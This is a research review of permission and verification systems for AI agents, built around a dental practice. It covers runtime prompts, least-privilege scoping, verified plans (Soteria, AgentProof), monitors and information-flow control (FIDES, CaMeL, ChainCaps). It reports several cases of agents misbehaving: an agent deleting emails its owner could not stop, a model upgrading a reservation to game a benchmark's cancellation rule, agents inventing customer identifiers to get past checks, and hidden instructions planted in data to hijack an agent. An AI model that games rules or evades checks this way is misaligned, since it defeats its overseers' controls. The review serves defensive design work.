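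For the dental practice, the predictor's errors matter more than its average performance. With all the history, it wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people wanted to refuse. That might be tolerable for film preferences, but not for patient notes. Using only confident predictions reduces the mistakes, but the person must still decide roughly three quarters of the requests.

The predictor also faced an easier task than a product would, because Wu and colleagues tested it only on "always" and "never" answers. When the assistant asked for data it needed, more than half of all answers were some form of "ask me next time". The 85.1% therefore excludes the decisions on which participants declined to give a lasting answer, as Yan's participants also did.

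Newer models may predict better than o3-mini, which is from early 2025. But no model can infer from past decisions that Dentalia phoned yesterday. Wu and colleagues present the predictor as a proof of concept and recommend sending uncertain requests to the person and letting them revoke earlier decisions. A product could also use predictions to suggest a rule for the manager to confirm, which would make a wrong guess less harmful, although the study didn't test this.

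### Making narrow rules from a prompt

Conleash, a program by Li and colleagues, sits between an agent and its MCP tools. It turns a runtime prompt into a standing rule and lets the person choose how broadly the rule applies.

Suppose the agent wants to search a folder of suppliers' price lists. An ordinary "Always allow" would approve the search tool itself, so the agent could later search the folder with patient records without asking. Conleash works as follows:

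1. A model describes the call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as read or delete.
2. Ordinary logic software compares these properties with the user's earlier decisions. If an earlier permission covers all four, the call runs.
3. If the call breaks a fixed prohibition, such as "never send files outside this folder to anyone external", Conleash blocks it. No other permission can override the prohibition.
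4. In all other cases, Conleash asks. The manager could allow only this file, everything in the price list folder, or a wider area, and the answer becomes a rule for later calls.

If the manager allows searches in the price list folder, the agent can search there again without a prompt, but a search in the patient folder still triggers one. The manager never has to imagine future cases, because each rule starts from an action the agent has just proposed.

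Li and colleagues compared Conleash with ordinary prompts, which offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" for a whole tool. They recruited 16 people through university department mailing lists and LinkedIn. Nine used AI assistants daily. Each person completed three tasks with Conleash and three with the ordinary prompts. Participants made 46.3% of their decisions permanent with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. Earlier permissions let 41.9% of the calls run without a prompt. Fifteen people preferred Conleash and one had no preference.

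These people were much more willing to commit to a decision than Yan's participants, who chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, probably because the permissions were narrower and each person had a real case in front of them. The comparison is loose, though, because the two groups had different backgrounds and did different tasks.

The study also doesn't show whether Conleash protects people better, because Li and colleagues report how often participants granted lasting permissions but not how often they refused actions that went too far. Four of the six comparison tasks contained such actions, like emailing confidential figures to an outside contractor. Conleash prompts the user again when the agent crosses a boundary, which Li and colleagues count as a chance to intervene. Given the results of Yan's experiment, we can't assume that people will use that chance to refuse.

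The evidence for the fixed prohibitions is stronger because they don't depend on a later answer. In three further tasks, the 16 participants wrote 48 prohibitions in their own words and then worked with a live agent. Conleash translated and enforced 45. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

### Tests with simulated users

The largest numbers for Conleash come from tests without human users. Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 984 task records with 3,538 tool calls. A model generated the records, and the researchers reviewed them. In the tests, a program stood in for the user and chose "Always Allow" at every prompt. Conleash made the expected decision in 98.2% of the calls. It let 98.3% of the harmless calls run and caught 99.4% of those that should have led to a prompt or a block.

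The expected decisions came from running Conleash's own method on correct descriptions of the calls. The test therefore shows that the software follows its definition of a boundary and that the model usually describes calls correctly. It can't show that the boundaries match what people want.

Li and colleagues found a similar result on real work when they replayed 50 sessions from six software developers, with 1,435 calls. Conleash detected 278 of the 291 boundary crossings, which the researchers had again identified using Conleash's definition. A permanent permission for a whole tool detects none of them because it applies regardless of what the tool is working on.

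Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) use simulated users for a broader comparison in *Janus*. Their platform lets researchers test different ways of involving the user on the same agent. They built six permission assistants and tried them in three scenarios with three simulated users. One of their examples shows why no single method is enough. Someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and only the owner of the inbox knows whether the sender is really a relative.

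Brigham and colleagues conclude that the user's input can greatly improve privacy and security, that help from a model can reduce the effort of deciding, and that no design works best everywhere. They also found that a realistic evaluation has to include fatigue. Simulation lets researchers repeat the same day with each design, which they can't do with people, but it can show only what follows from their assumptions about the user. Tests with people are needed to find out whether help from a model makes deciding easier and how quickly a dental practice's manager would tire.

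### Choices for a product

The evidence favours setting a rule in advance wherever the person can make it narrow, and keeping prompts for cases where the person is likely to know something the rule doesn't account for. The dental practice could apply this as follows.

| Action | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar and contacts | Allow | R1 permits it for every task |
| Send a standard reminder to the patient concerned | Allow, after a short delay | The recipient comes from the appointment, so the manager has little to judge |
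| Send any other message | Never | No rule permits it, and a prompt would invite approval |
| Pay a listed supplier within the limits of R3 | Allow | The manager has already set the payees and amounts |
| Pay a listed supplier more than €200 | Ask | The manager may know why the bill is unusually high |
| Pay anyone else | Never, until the manager changes the list | A prompt could lead to a hurried approval of a false invoice |

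Only one of the 35 people with standing rules in Yan's experiment chose "allow" for spending money in general. Yan suggests setting rules by recipient, amount, purpose or type of data, because "pay Dentalia up to €200" is easier to accept than "spend money". Conleash gives some support for narrower rules, but it tested only 16 people, mostly on tasks involving files, commands and messages. Nobody has tested whether laypeople with narrower rules choose "ask" less often and also block more overreach.

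A product could suggest such a rule after the manager has approved several payments to the same supplier. Yan also proposes this, with the user confirming each suggestion, but didn't test it. The risk is that people who approve two thirds of overreach when asked would sometimes confirm a rule based on careless approvals. Michael and Roesner also warn that a decision about one case may not suit later ones. The suggestion should therefore name the payee and the limit, and the manager should be able to delete the rule later. Not every product allows this kind of reversal. For example, Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw an agent's access to a folder in a session that already had it.

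Another of Yan's untested proposals is a preview that shows the manager what "ask" would do before they choose it. The vendor could run a proposed rule against the practice's past month of tool calls and report, for example, that "ask before spending money" would have produced 23 prompts, along with three typical ones. The manager might then prefer a limit. A new practice has no past calls, so the vendor would have to invent examples. Neither kind of preview can include an action that nobody has thought of.

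For reversible actions, Yan suggests a countdown instead of a prompt. Either the action goes ahead unless the person cancels it in time, or the person can undo it afterwards. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about being able to undo an action, which suggests that people would value this, but neither study tested it. For the practice, the software could hold each reminder for ten minutes and show a list of waiting messages. It could also hold a payment before sending it to the bank.

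A delayed action goes ahead unless someone cancels it, so the delay protects the practice only if someone is watching. Summer Yue saw her agent deleting emails but couldn't stop it from her phone. The cancel button has to work from wherever the manager is, and the enforcement point has to carry out the cancellation without relying on the agent. Some effects can't be reversed. A patient's notes can't be taken back once the agent has sent them to an outsider, so that action needs a "never" rule.

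## Composing a workflow from permitted steps

A standing rule or a runtime prompt decides one tool call at a time, but most requests need several calls. If the manager asks the agent to remind tomorrow's patients and pay the Dentalia invoice, the agent has to read the calendar, look up phone numbers, send messages and make a payment. A workflow is a sequence of calls like this one, or a graph of calls with branches. The policy can allow every call in a workflow that is still wrong as a whole, for instance because the agent pays for a delivery before checking that it has arrived.

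Composing a workflow is a search problem with three inputs:

- a goal, meaning a condition that should hold at the end, such as "every patient booked for tomorrow has received one reminder"
- a set of tools, with what each one needs and what it changes
- a policy, which can include rules about the order of calls

A solution is a sequence of calls in which the policy allows each call when it runs, the sequence as a whole breaks no rule, and the goal is met at the end.

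Sometimes there is no solution. If the practice has already paid €450 this week, R3 doesn't let the agent pay Dentalia's €180 until next week. An agent that searches hard for a permitted route might pay €50 now and €130 on Monday. This breaks no rule, but the manager never agreed to pay bills in instalments. It would be better for the agent to report that it can't reach the goal this week.

### Assigning people to fixed steps

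Security researchers studied a related problem, called workflow satisfiability, long before language models existed. The steps are fixed, and the task is to assign each one to a person authorised to do it while meeting constraints that link the steps. The best-known constraint is separation of duties, which requires different people for two steps so that nobody can commit fraud alone.

Suppose the dental practice wants a different party to carry out each of three steps: ordering supplies, approving the invoice and paying it. The manager may do all three, while the receptionist and the agent may each order and pay. In one valid assignment, the agent orders, the manager approves and the receptionist pays. When the receptionist is on leave, only two parties remain for three steps, so no valid assignment exists and the order has to wait.

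Trying every assignment of n people to k steps can take n^k attempts. Qihua Wang and Ninghui Li showed in 2010 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They also showed that if each constraint only requires two steps to be done by the same person or by different people, the difficulty comes from the number of steps, which is usually small. For such constraints, Jason Crampton, Gregory Gutin and Anders Yeo later reduced the exponential part of the work to 2^k. With ten steps and ten people, 2^k is 1,024, compared with ten billion possible assignments.

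Agents reverse this problem, since the actor is usually fixed and the steps still have to be chosen. Separation of duties still applies, and an agent that both orders and pays would violate it. Giving the two steps to different agents would satisfy the constraint, but the same forged invoice could fool both agents if they use the same model and both read it, so it is safer to leave one of the steps to a person.

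### Choosing the smallest set of permissions

Software can work out the least access an agent needs for a task before the agent starts. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for agents working in people's online accounts. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026), the system works out which OAuth scopes contain which others, across ten applications, and then solves an integer program over a cost model.

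An integer program looks for the cheapest choice of whole numbers that satisfies a set of conditions. Here each number is 1 if the agent gets a scope and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose full mail access costs 10, read access 2 and send access 3, and the task needs both reading and sending:

```
minimise    10*full + 2*read + 3*send
such that   full + read >= 1     (something allows reading)
            full + send >= 1     (something allows sending)
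            full, read, send are each 0 or 1
```

Full access alone satisfies both conditions at a cost of 10. Read and send together satisfy them at a cost of 5, so the program chooses those two. A larger task adds one condition for each operation it needs.

The program's choice depends on the weight assigned to each permission. If someone had given full access a weight of 4, the program would have chosen it, and the agent could also have deleted mail. A solver is guaranteed to find the set with the lowest total weight, but it can't check whether the weights reflect the risks. Even so, it is likely to be more reliable than asking a model which permissions a task needs. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models both left out permissions that a task required and granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling such a model to be stricter would address only the second error.

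Xu asked whether a task has a smallest set of permissions that is enough to complete it. One set is smaller than another if the other allows everything it allows and more. Xu tested this on tasks built from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. In Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 and related services, 29.8% to 33.3% of the tasks had no smallest set, because at least two sets were sufficient and could not shrink further, and neither contained the other. For tasks built from Google's groups of related operations, the figure was 3.2%.

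For example, two Google scopes allow an application to read the description of a BigQuery database project. One covers 286 operations in 10 services and includes the right to change data. The other covers 565 operations in 27 services but is read-only. A scoring model's choice between them depends on whether its weights favour breadth or write access. Xu compared such pairs on four measures of risk: the number of operations, the number of writes, the number of services and the administrative functions. Two of the measures ranked the scopes in opposite orders in 28.7% of the Google pairs and 15.7% to 23.4% of the Microsoft pairs.

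Models don't settle the choice either. When Xu offered six frontier models a mixture of minimal and larger sets, they chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of the decisions another option matched or beat their choice on all four measures. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. A non-expert could answer a suitably worded question, such as "Should the agent be able to read more but change nothing, or read less but be able to change what it reads?"

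Xu also found that an agent rarely needs to know its whole plan before requesting access. In 98.8% to 99.5% of 23,448 workflows built from Google's tables, requesting the minimum access for each step led to the minimum for the whole workflow. These workflows don't come from deployed agents, so the rates describe the permission tables, not everyday use.

### Checking a workflow that is fixed in advance

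A vendor can avoid much of the search by building common workflows, such as the daily reminders, before the product ships. Several frameworks for building agents store a workflow as a graph. Its nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a person's approval, and its edges show which step can come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts this graph from four frameworks and checks it without running the agent.

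AgentProof checks the graph's structure in six ways. It tests whether the agent can reach every exit, whether every step it can reach leads to an exit, and whether any step is a dead end. It also checks that every branch has a condition, that every tool step names its tools, and that the graph includes a person's approval. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. AgentProof reports the dead end and the path to it. An ordinary test would find the mistake only if it included a normal-priority email.

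The basic approval check is weak because it only tests whether the graph contains an approval step anywhere. A stricter, optional check removes all approval steps and searches from the start again. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some route bypasses approval. The dental practice's vendor could use the stricter check for payments, but would first have to create a separate tool for payments over €200, because R3 lets small invoices through without approval and the graph contains only tools, not amounts.

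AgentProof can also check rules about the order of steps along every path through the graph. It handles graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. Of the 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues built themselves, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring a person's approval. They note that these figures show what the program can detect, not how common the defects are in real products.

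For one framework, AgentProof relies partly on step names to identify which steps involve a person, so a misleading name could produce a false pass. It doesn't check the text the model writes. If the framework changes the graph while the agent is running, the earlier result no longer applies.

### Checking a plan that the agent has just made

A fixed graph can't cover a request that nobody foresaw. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, have a model write a new plan for each task and verify it before the agent calls any tool. Soteria uses two kinds of formal statement:

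- A contract states what must hold before a tool runs and what the tool guarantees afterwards. A payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number.
- A policy specification restricts the sequence of calls. For an airline, one specification requires that before the agent cancels a reservation, it has checked that the customer hasn't flown any part of it.

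In slightly simplified notation, the airline rule reads:

```
for every call   c  = cancel_reservation(r)
there is a call  c' = check_no_flown(r)
such that        c' comes before c  and  c' returned true
```

R2 could be written in this notation. For every reminder, the agent must use a number returned by an earlier contact lookup for the patient on the appointment. Soteria can also require a value to come from a particular tool, as when a refund must be based on the reservation's details. That requirement alone would be too weak for R2, because Soteria's record of where a value came from doesn't distinguish between two calls to the same tool. The rule must also compare the number the agent uses with the one returned for that patient, or the agent could send one patient's reminder to another patient's number.

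The plan itself is a graph of states. The agent moves from one state to the next by calling a tool, and conditions called guards decide which branch it takes. He and colleagues give this plan for cancelling a reservation, here in shortened form:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(id)            then CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hours = hours_since_booking(resv)     then CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hours <= 24 then DO_CANCEL
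              otherwise NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel_reservation(id)                then DONE
```

Soteria translates the plan into a form that Dafny, an automated program verifier, can check. It makes three checks:

1. **Contracts.** At each call, everything known so far must imply that the tool's requirements hold. For `cancel_reservation`, the verifier uses what the earlier tools guarantee about their results.
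2. **Progress.** The agent must be able to reach every state, and at least one branch must always be open. The two branches in `CHECK_RULES` cover every number of hours. If they had said "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would have left the agent stuck.
3. **Policy.** The verifier keeps a log of the calls along every possible path and tests the specifications wherever a path ends.

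The cancellation plan passes the progress check but fails the policy check because, on the path to `DONE`, the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown segments. Soteria rejects the plan and returns the failed rule to the model, which can then add `check_no_flown` before the cancellation and try again. The main experiments allowed eight retries.

Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria also has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A larger plan can call these sub-plans like tools, and each has its own contract. With the library, 65 of 68 planning attempts on the airline tasks ended in a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

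### What the proof adds to a runtime monitor

Verification doesn't always succeed, and the agent may depart from a verified plan. Soteria therefore has a monitor that compares each proposed call with the contracts, the specifications and the calls made so far. It blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent can then look for an alternative in the rest of the plan. If the planner runs out of retries, the agent works from the best partly verified plan, and the monitor still checks its calls. A stricter mode accepts only fully verified plans and allows only the calls in them.

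He et al. tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. They compared it with an agent that had no guardrail, one that had a model judge its calls, and two that used rule-based monitors without a verified plan. With Soteria, the agent never broke a specification, which gave it 100% conformance. The highest conformance of any alternative, for any model and benchmark, was 93%. The next table shows task success, which counts a task only if the agent completed it without breaking a specification. Each cell gives the best alternative's result first and Soteria's second.

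| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Files, documents and terminal (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, and Soteria's average success is 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. The largest gain came mostly from Opus completing retail requests, rather than from blocking. Without a guardrail, Opus often collected all the information for a request and then passed the customer to a human, so it made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. With a plan that specified which change to make and when, it made the change in all of those tasks.

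The monitor enforces the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations, so the 100% shows that the monitor works, but not that the formulas capture the airline's policy. A model drafted the formulas, and the researchers checked them by hand against the policy, clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. The researchers still found formulas to correct and add when they reviewed the results. The dental practice's manager couldn't do this work, because the formulas are no easier to read than Cedar.

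The perfect conformance also comes from the monitor rather than the proofs. When He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's violations went from 13 with an unverified plan to 10 with verification, 12 with sub-plans and 0 with the monitor. Gemini's went from 27 to 24, 22 and 0 over the same steps. Proofs can still establish before the first call that a required later step will follow, such as rereading a file after writing it. A monitor that only blocks calls can't make the agent take that step.

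Some of Soteria's gains are uncertain, and some come with fewer completed tasks or higher costs. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% on the airline tasks and the better rule-based monitor averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On the file and document tasks, Opus completed 18.6% with Soteria and 30.2% without a guardrail if violations are ignored. Haiku also completed fewer with Soteria. On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria cost about two to seven times as much as the same model without a guardrail, because it makes a new plan at each conversation turn. It was cheaper on the file and document tasks, which need only one plan.

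Rules about sequences can also leave loopholes. In one run without a guardrail, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it and received full credit on the benchmark. Soteria's published formula for eligibility accepts a cancellation if an earlier lookup showed business class. An agent could apparently satisfy it by upgrading the reservation, looking it up again and then cancelling. Each step would be permitted, as with the Dentalia instalments, and only someone who knew the rule's purpose would object.

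### Guarantees for plans made on the spot

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. It found no method that both gave guarantees for a complete plan and scaled to open-ended plans made while the agent works. Methods such as AgentProof cover every path through a graph, but the graph must exist beforehand. Monitors can handle new plans, but they can check only the steps the agent has already proposed.

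Soteria appeared after the survey's search in May 2026 and fills part of this gap. Its model writes a new plan for each request, and the verifier checks every path through it. But the plans can't loop back to an earlier state, and they use a known set of tools with hand-checked contracts in a domain with a few dozen formulas. The proof also assumes that tools behave as their contracts state. Soteria stops if a result breaks a contract, but by then the tool has already run. A dental practice with a handful of tools fits these limits much better than a general assistant that finds new tools as it works.

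The survey also reports a result that seems to conflict with Soteria's. In one study of customer service tasks, a system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked a direct route, the agents invented customer identifiers to get past the checks and kept failing. Soteria succeeded much more often on similar tasks, which suggests that a verified plan helps an agent recover. But the comparison is rough because the earlier study used two small open-weight models and its tasks were not the same. Dantas and colleagues give the earlier study's result their lowest grade of certainty because nobody has replicated it.

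Other systems may also have existed outside the 38 studies. One person did the survey's original screening. When three of the survey's authors later repeated the search, they agreed on ten eligible papers that the survey had missed, all dating from before the original search. *APPA* (2026) mentions another system, ACE, that checks an abstract plan before turning it into actual calls.

One of the 38 studies, VeriPlan, concerns non-experts directly. It checks a schedule written by a model against a person's rules, and in a study with 12 people it improved the plans and the participants' satisfaction. He and colleagues point out that VeriPlan's plans are lists of steps without branches. For the manager, a list may be enough for many requests and is much easier to read than a graph.

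### Planning with less access and fewer prompts

A plan can follow every rule and still use more access than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. It proposes showing the agent a price for access while it plans.

Under this proposal, an agent always has a small baseline of access and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. Each loan expires, and while it lasts it uses up a budget that slowly refills. The price per minute depends on three factors:

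- Power: reading counts 1, writing 3 and administering 9.
- Danger: a session must never combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to affect the outside world. With one of these, the price is multiplied by 1.5, and with two by 3. The system refuses the third at any price.
- Repetition: each recent request makes the next one more expensive.

Suppose a coding agent has read public comments, which are untrusted, and must now repair a program. Reading the code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to publish changes adds 3 for writing and introduces the second dangerous property, which raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 3. Reading and writing together therefore cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, or 14 with the surcharge for repetition. An agent that reads for six minutes, then reads and writes for six more and returns both permissions, spends 9 + 84 = 93 units. Borrowing both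 permissions for 20 minutes at the start would cost 240 units. These numbers come from an illustrative simulation and show only how the pricing works.

The component that issues credentials enforces the limits even if the agent ignores the prices. The budget limits how much extra access the agent gets and for how long, but not the damage it can do, because leaking a file takes seconds. Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether agents will respond to prices, and warn that an agent might save its budget by giving up on the task. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) addresses a closely related question.

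PRUDENTIA instead plans an agent's steps so that the overseer has fewer actions to approve. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built it on FIDES, a system that labels data as trusted or untrusted. Once an agent under FIDES reads untrusted text, it needs a person's approval for consequential actions. But the agent's planner doesn't account for these rules, so the agent may open an untrusted email unnecessarily and then trigger an approval prompt at every later step.

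PRUDENTIA's planner has access to the labels and rules, so it can leave an email unopened when the task doesn't depend on its contents, or prompt the person to endorse the email as trustworthy. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. According to Kolluri and colleagues, PRUDENTIA prompts the person only when it opens data that needs endorsement or when a call fails a policy check, although Michael and Roesner described it as requiring a decision at every query.

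On the AgentDojo benchmark, PRUDENTIA with OpenAI's o4-mini needed an average of 19.2 interventions across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%. With o3-mini and no interventions allowed, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and an agent that needs approval for every consequential action 24.3%.

These tests assume that the person always decides correctly, which Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt. Endorsement also makes a mistake more harmful, since one "yes" to a forged email would clear all ten actions. For the dental practice, endorsing a list that the manager wrote is reasonable, but endorsing an email from an unknown supplier is riskier than approving its requests one by one.

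### Splitting a request into approved stages

Some requests include a decision that only the user can make. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve". If the agent received permission for the whole request at once, it could delete records while still searching. Zhu and Wang's system issues a separate intent certificate for each stage. A certificate is a short-lived record of the kinds of action, the data and the effects that the request justifies. The first certificate covers only reading and summarising. The second covers deleting one named record, and the system issues it only after the user has chosen that record and confirmed.

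The manager's request, "Show me the bills that are due and pay the ones I tick," would work the same way. In the first stage, the agent has no payment tool, so a hidden instruction in a bill can't trigger a payment. In the second, it can pay only the ticked bills. If the agent changes the payee after the manager confirms, the payment no longer matches the certificate and the system refuses it.

A certificate can only narrow the existing policy, because every call must pass both. So if a model misreads the manager's request, the agent still can't exceed R3. But it could do something R3 allows that the manager didn't ask for, such as paying a second Dentalia bill. Zhu and Wang prove that the system never goes beyond the fixed policy. Their guarantee that it also stays within the request depends on an accurate certificate and a correct description of what each tool does.

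In 306 trials with real models, the system completed no unsafe action. But it accepted actions beyond the request at rates of 9% to 27%, always as drafts awaiting review. A stricter way of preparing the certificates removed these drafts but blocked much of the useful work. With the looser setting, the practice would rely on the manager to notice a wrong payment among the drafts.

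## Checking where data goes when permitted steps are combined

Every call in a workflow can pass its own check while the workflow as a whole breaks R4. Suppose the dental practice lets its agent write its own messages. The manager asks it to remind a patient, Anna Berg, of tomorrow's appointment and to mention anything she should prepare:

1. The agent reads the appointment and Anna's phone number, as R1 permits.
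2. It reads her notes, as R4 permits.
3. It summarises the notes in two sentences, which no rule forbids.
4. It sends the reminder, including the summary, to Anna's own number, as R2 permits.

Details of Anna's treatment have now left the practice, which R4 forbids even if the recipient is the patient. A check on step 4 finds the right phone number and an ordinary text message. Searching the message for sentences from the notes wouldn't help much, because the summary uses different words.

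Restricted data can lose its restriction as it passes through several permitted calls, even without an attacker. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this permission laundering. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities appeared only when several tools ran together.

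The narrow `send_reminder` tool avoids the problem, but with any tool that accepts free text, the enforcement point needs a record of where the text came from.

### Labels that stay with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to data when it enters the system. The label stays with the data through every copy, summary or translation. Software checks the label at each sink, a place where the data has an effect outside the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends using such labels in addition to least privilege.

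A confidentiality label records who may read the data. It can be as simple as "public" or "secret", or it can list the permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result:

```
readers(notes)       = {dentist, manager}
readers(appointment) = {dentist, manager, receptionist, Anna}
readers(summary)     = readers(notes) ∩ readers(appointment)
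                     = {dentist, manager}
```

Anna isn't in the last set, so the enforcement point blocks step 4. It doesn't need to understand the summary.

An integrity label records whether data is trustworthy. Anything that draws on an untrusted source, such as an email from a stranger, is labeled untrusted too. This protects against planted instructions, because software can refuse a payment if untrusted text influenced the decision to make it.

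### FIDES and CaMeL

FIDES, the Microsoft system that PRUDENTIA is built on, applies both kinds of label to agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes its two basic policies. The first allows a consequential call only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The second allows the agent to send data only to people listed as readers on the data's label.

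The difference matters for R4. In their tests of PRUDENTIA, Kolluri and colleagues let a sending tool run if the call met either policy, reasoning that a call without untrusted influence is deliberate. Anna's notes come from her dentist and the request comes from the manager, both trusted sources, so the careless summary would count as deliberate and be sent. The practice has to require that every sending call meet the second policy, even if it already meets the first.

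A label that spreads to everything would soon leave the agent unable to act, so FIDES hides some data from the model that plans the work. If a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation so far, the planning model receives only a variable name, such as `note_1`. It can pass `note_1` to another tool without seeing the contents. It can also have a second, isolated model answer a question about the contents in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The second model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the data can't make it act. If the planning model reads the contents itself, the whole conversation takes on the stricter label.

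With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. It completed 8% more tasks on average than a simple agent under the same policy checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. But according to Kolluri and colleagues, designs of this kind complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than agents without such policies.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, separates the two models more strictly. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. For Anna's reminder, it might be:

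```
notes   = read_patient_notes("Anna Berg")
summary = ask_isolated_model("What should she prepare?", notes)
send_message("555-0142", summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program and records each value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks these records and allows or denies the call. An instruction planted in the notes could change the text of `summary` but could not add a fourth line to the program. `summary` inherits the readers of `notes`, so the policy denies the call in the last line.

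By then, CaMeL has already read the notes and made a model call. Like Soteria, CaMeLoT therefore checks the whole plan before anything runs and returns any violation to the planning model. Rules that depend on actual values or reader lists still have to be checked when the program runs.

Other successors extend the same approach. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) covers several cooperating agents, where an instruction planted in a database can travel from one agent to the next. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, in May 2026, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). The framework's confidentiality labels are "public" and "private".

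#### Information that leaks through decisions

Suppose the agent sends the standard reminder to everybody, but asks only patients on blood thinners to arrive early. The messages contain no text from the notes, but anyone who sees which patients were asked to arrive early learns who takes blood thinners. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES's basic tracking controls direct flows of data, and they state that it doesn't control what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. Preventing such inferences would, in effect, mean banning the agent from any action with outside effects after it reads confidential data.

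*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, covers some of this gap. If a plan branches on confidential data, every step inside the branch inherits that data's label. The request to arrive early would carry the notes' label even though its text is harmless.

### How ChainCaps works out where a value may go

The labels "public" and "private" are too coarse for the practice's data. Appointment details may go to the patient but not to a supplier, and notes may go to neither. A list of permitted readers can express these limits for people, but data can also end up in a file, a payment or a command. Jiang and colleagues' ChainCaps, which runs as an MCP proxy, therefore gives each value a budget, the set of sinks (destinations) it may still reach.

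When a tool produces a result, ChainCaps keeps only the sinks that appear in the budgets of all the inputs and in the tool's own limit:

```
budget(result) = limit(tool) ∩ budget(input 1) ∩ ... ∩ budget(input k)
```

The table works this out for Anna's summary. Someone has to fill in the first three rows in advance, and ChainCaps computes the last.

| Value or tool | Manager's screen | Practice's records | Message to patient | Message to supplier |
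|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patient notes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Limit of the summarising tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of both | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The agent may show the summary to the manager or save it in Anna's record. If the agent tries to send the summary to the patient, ChainCaps blocks the call because "message to patient" is missing from the summary's budget. A summary of only the appointment would still have "message to patient" in its budget, so the agent could send an ordinary reminder.

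Each sink has an operation and a scope, such as "write files in the reports folder". Permission for a scope also covers any narrower scope, such as one subfolder. A summarising tool on another company's server would itself be a sink, because data sent to it leaves the practice.

#### Why combining steps can't add permissions

Jiang and colleagues prove that if ChainCaps allows a call to a sink without a special release, then every source that contributed to the call had that sink in its budget from the start. They call this a non-amplification theorem.

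The proof follows a value through the workflow. At the source, the claim is true by definition. Each later step computes an intersection, which can remove sinks but never add one. A derived value's budget therefore contains only sinks that were in the original budget of every source behind it. ChainCaps allows the call only if the sink is in the budgets of all the contributing values, so the sink must also have been in each source's original budget. For R4, this means that no series of summaries, translations and copies can turn notes into something the agent may send.

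The theorem assumes that the budgets are right, that every relevant call passes through the proxy and that ChainCaps correctly identifies which sources contributed. It doesn't cover hidden channels, dishonest tools or what the model's provider receives.

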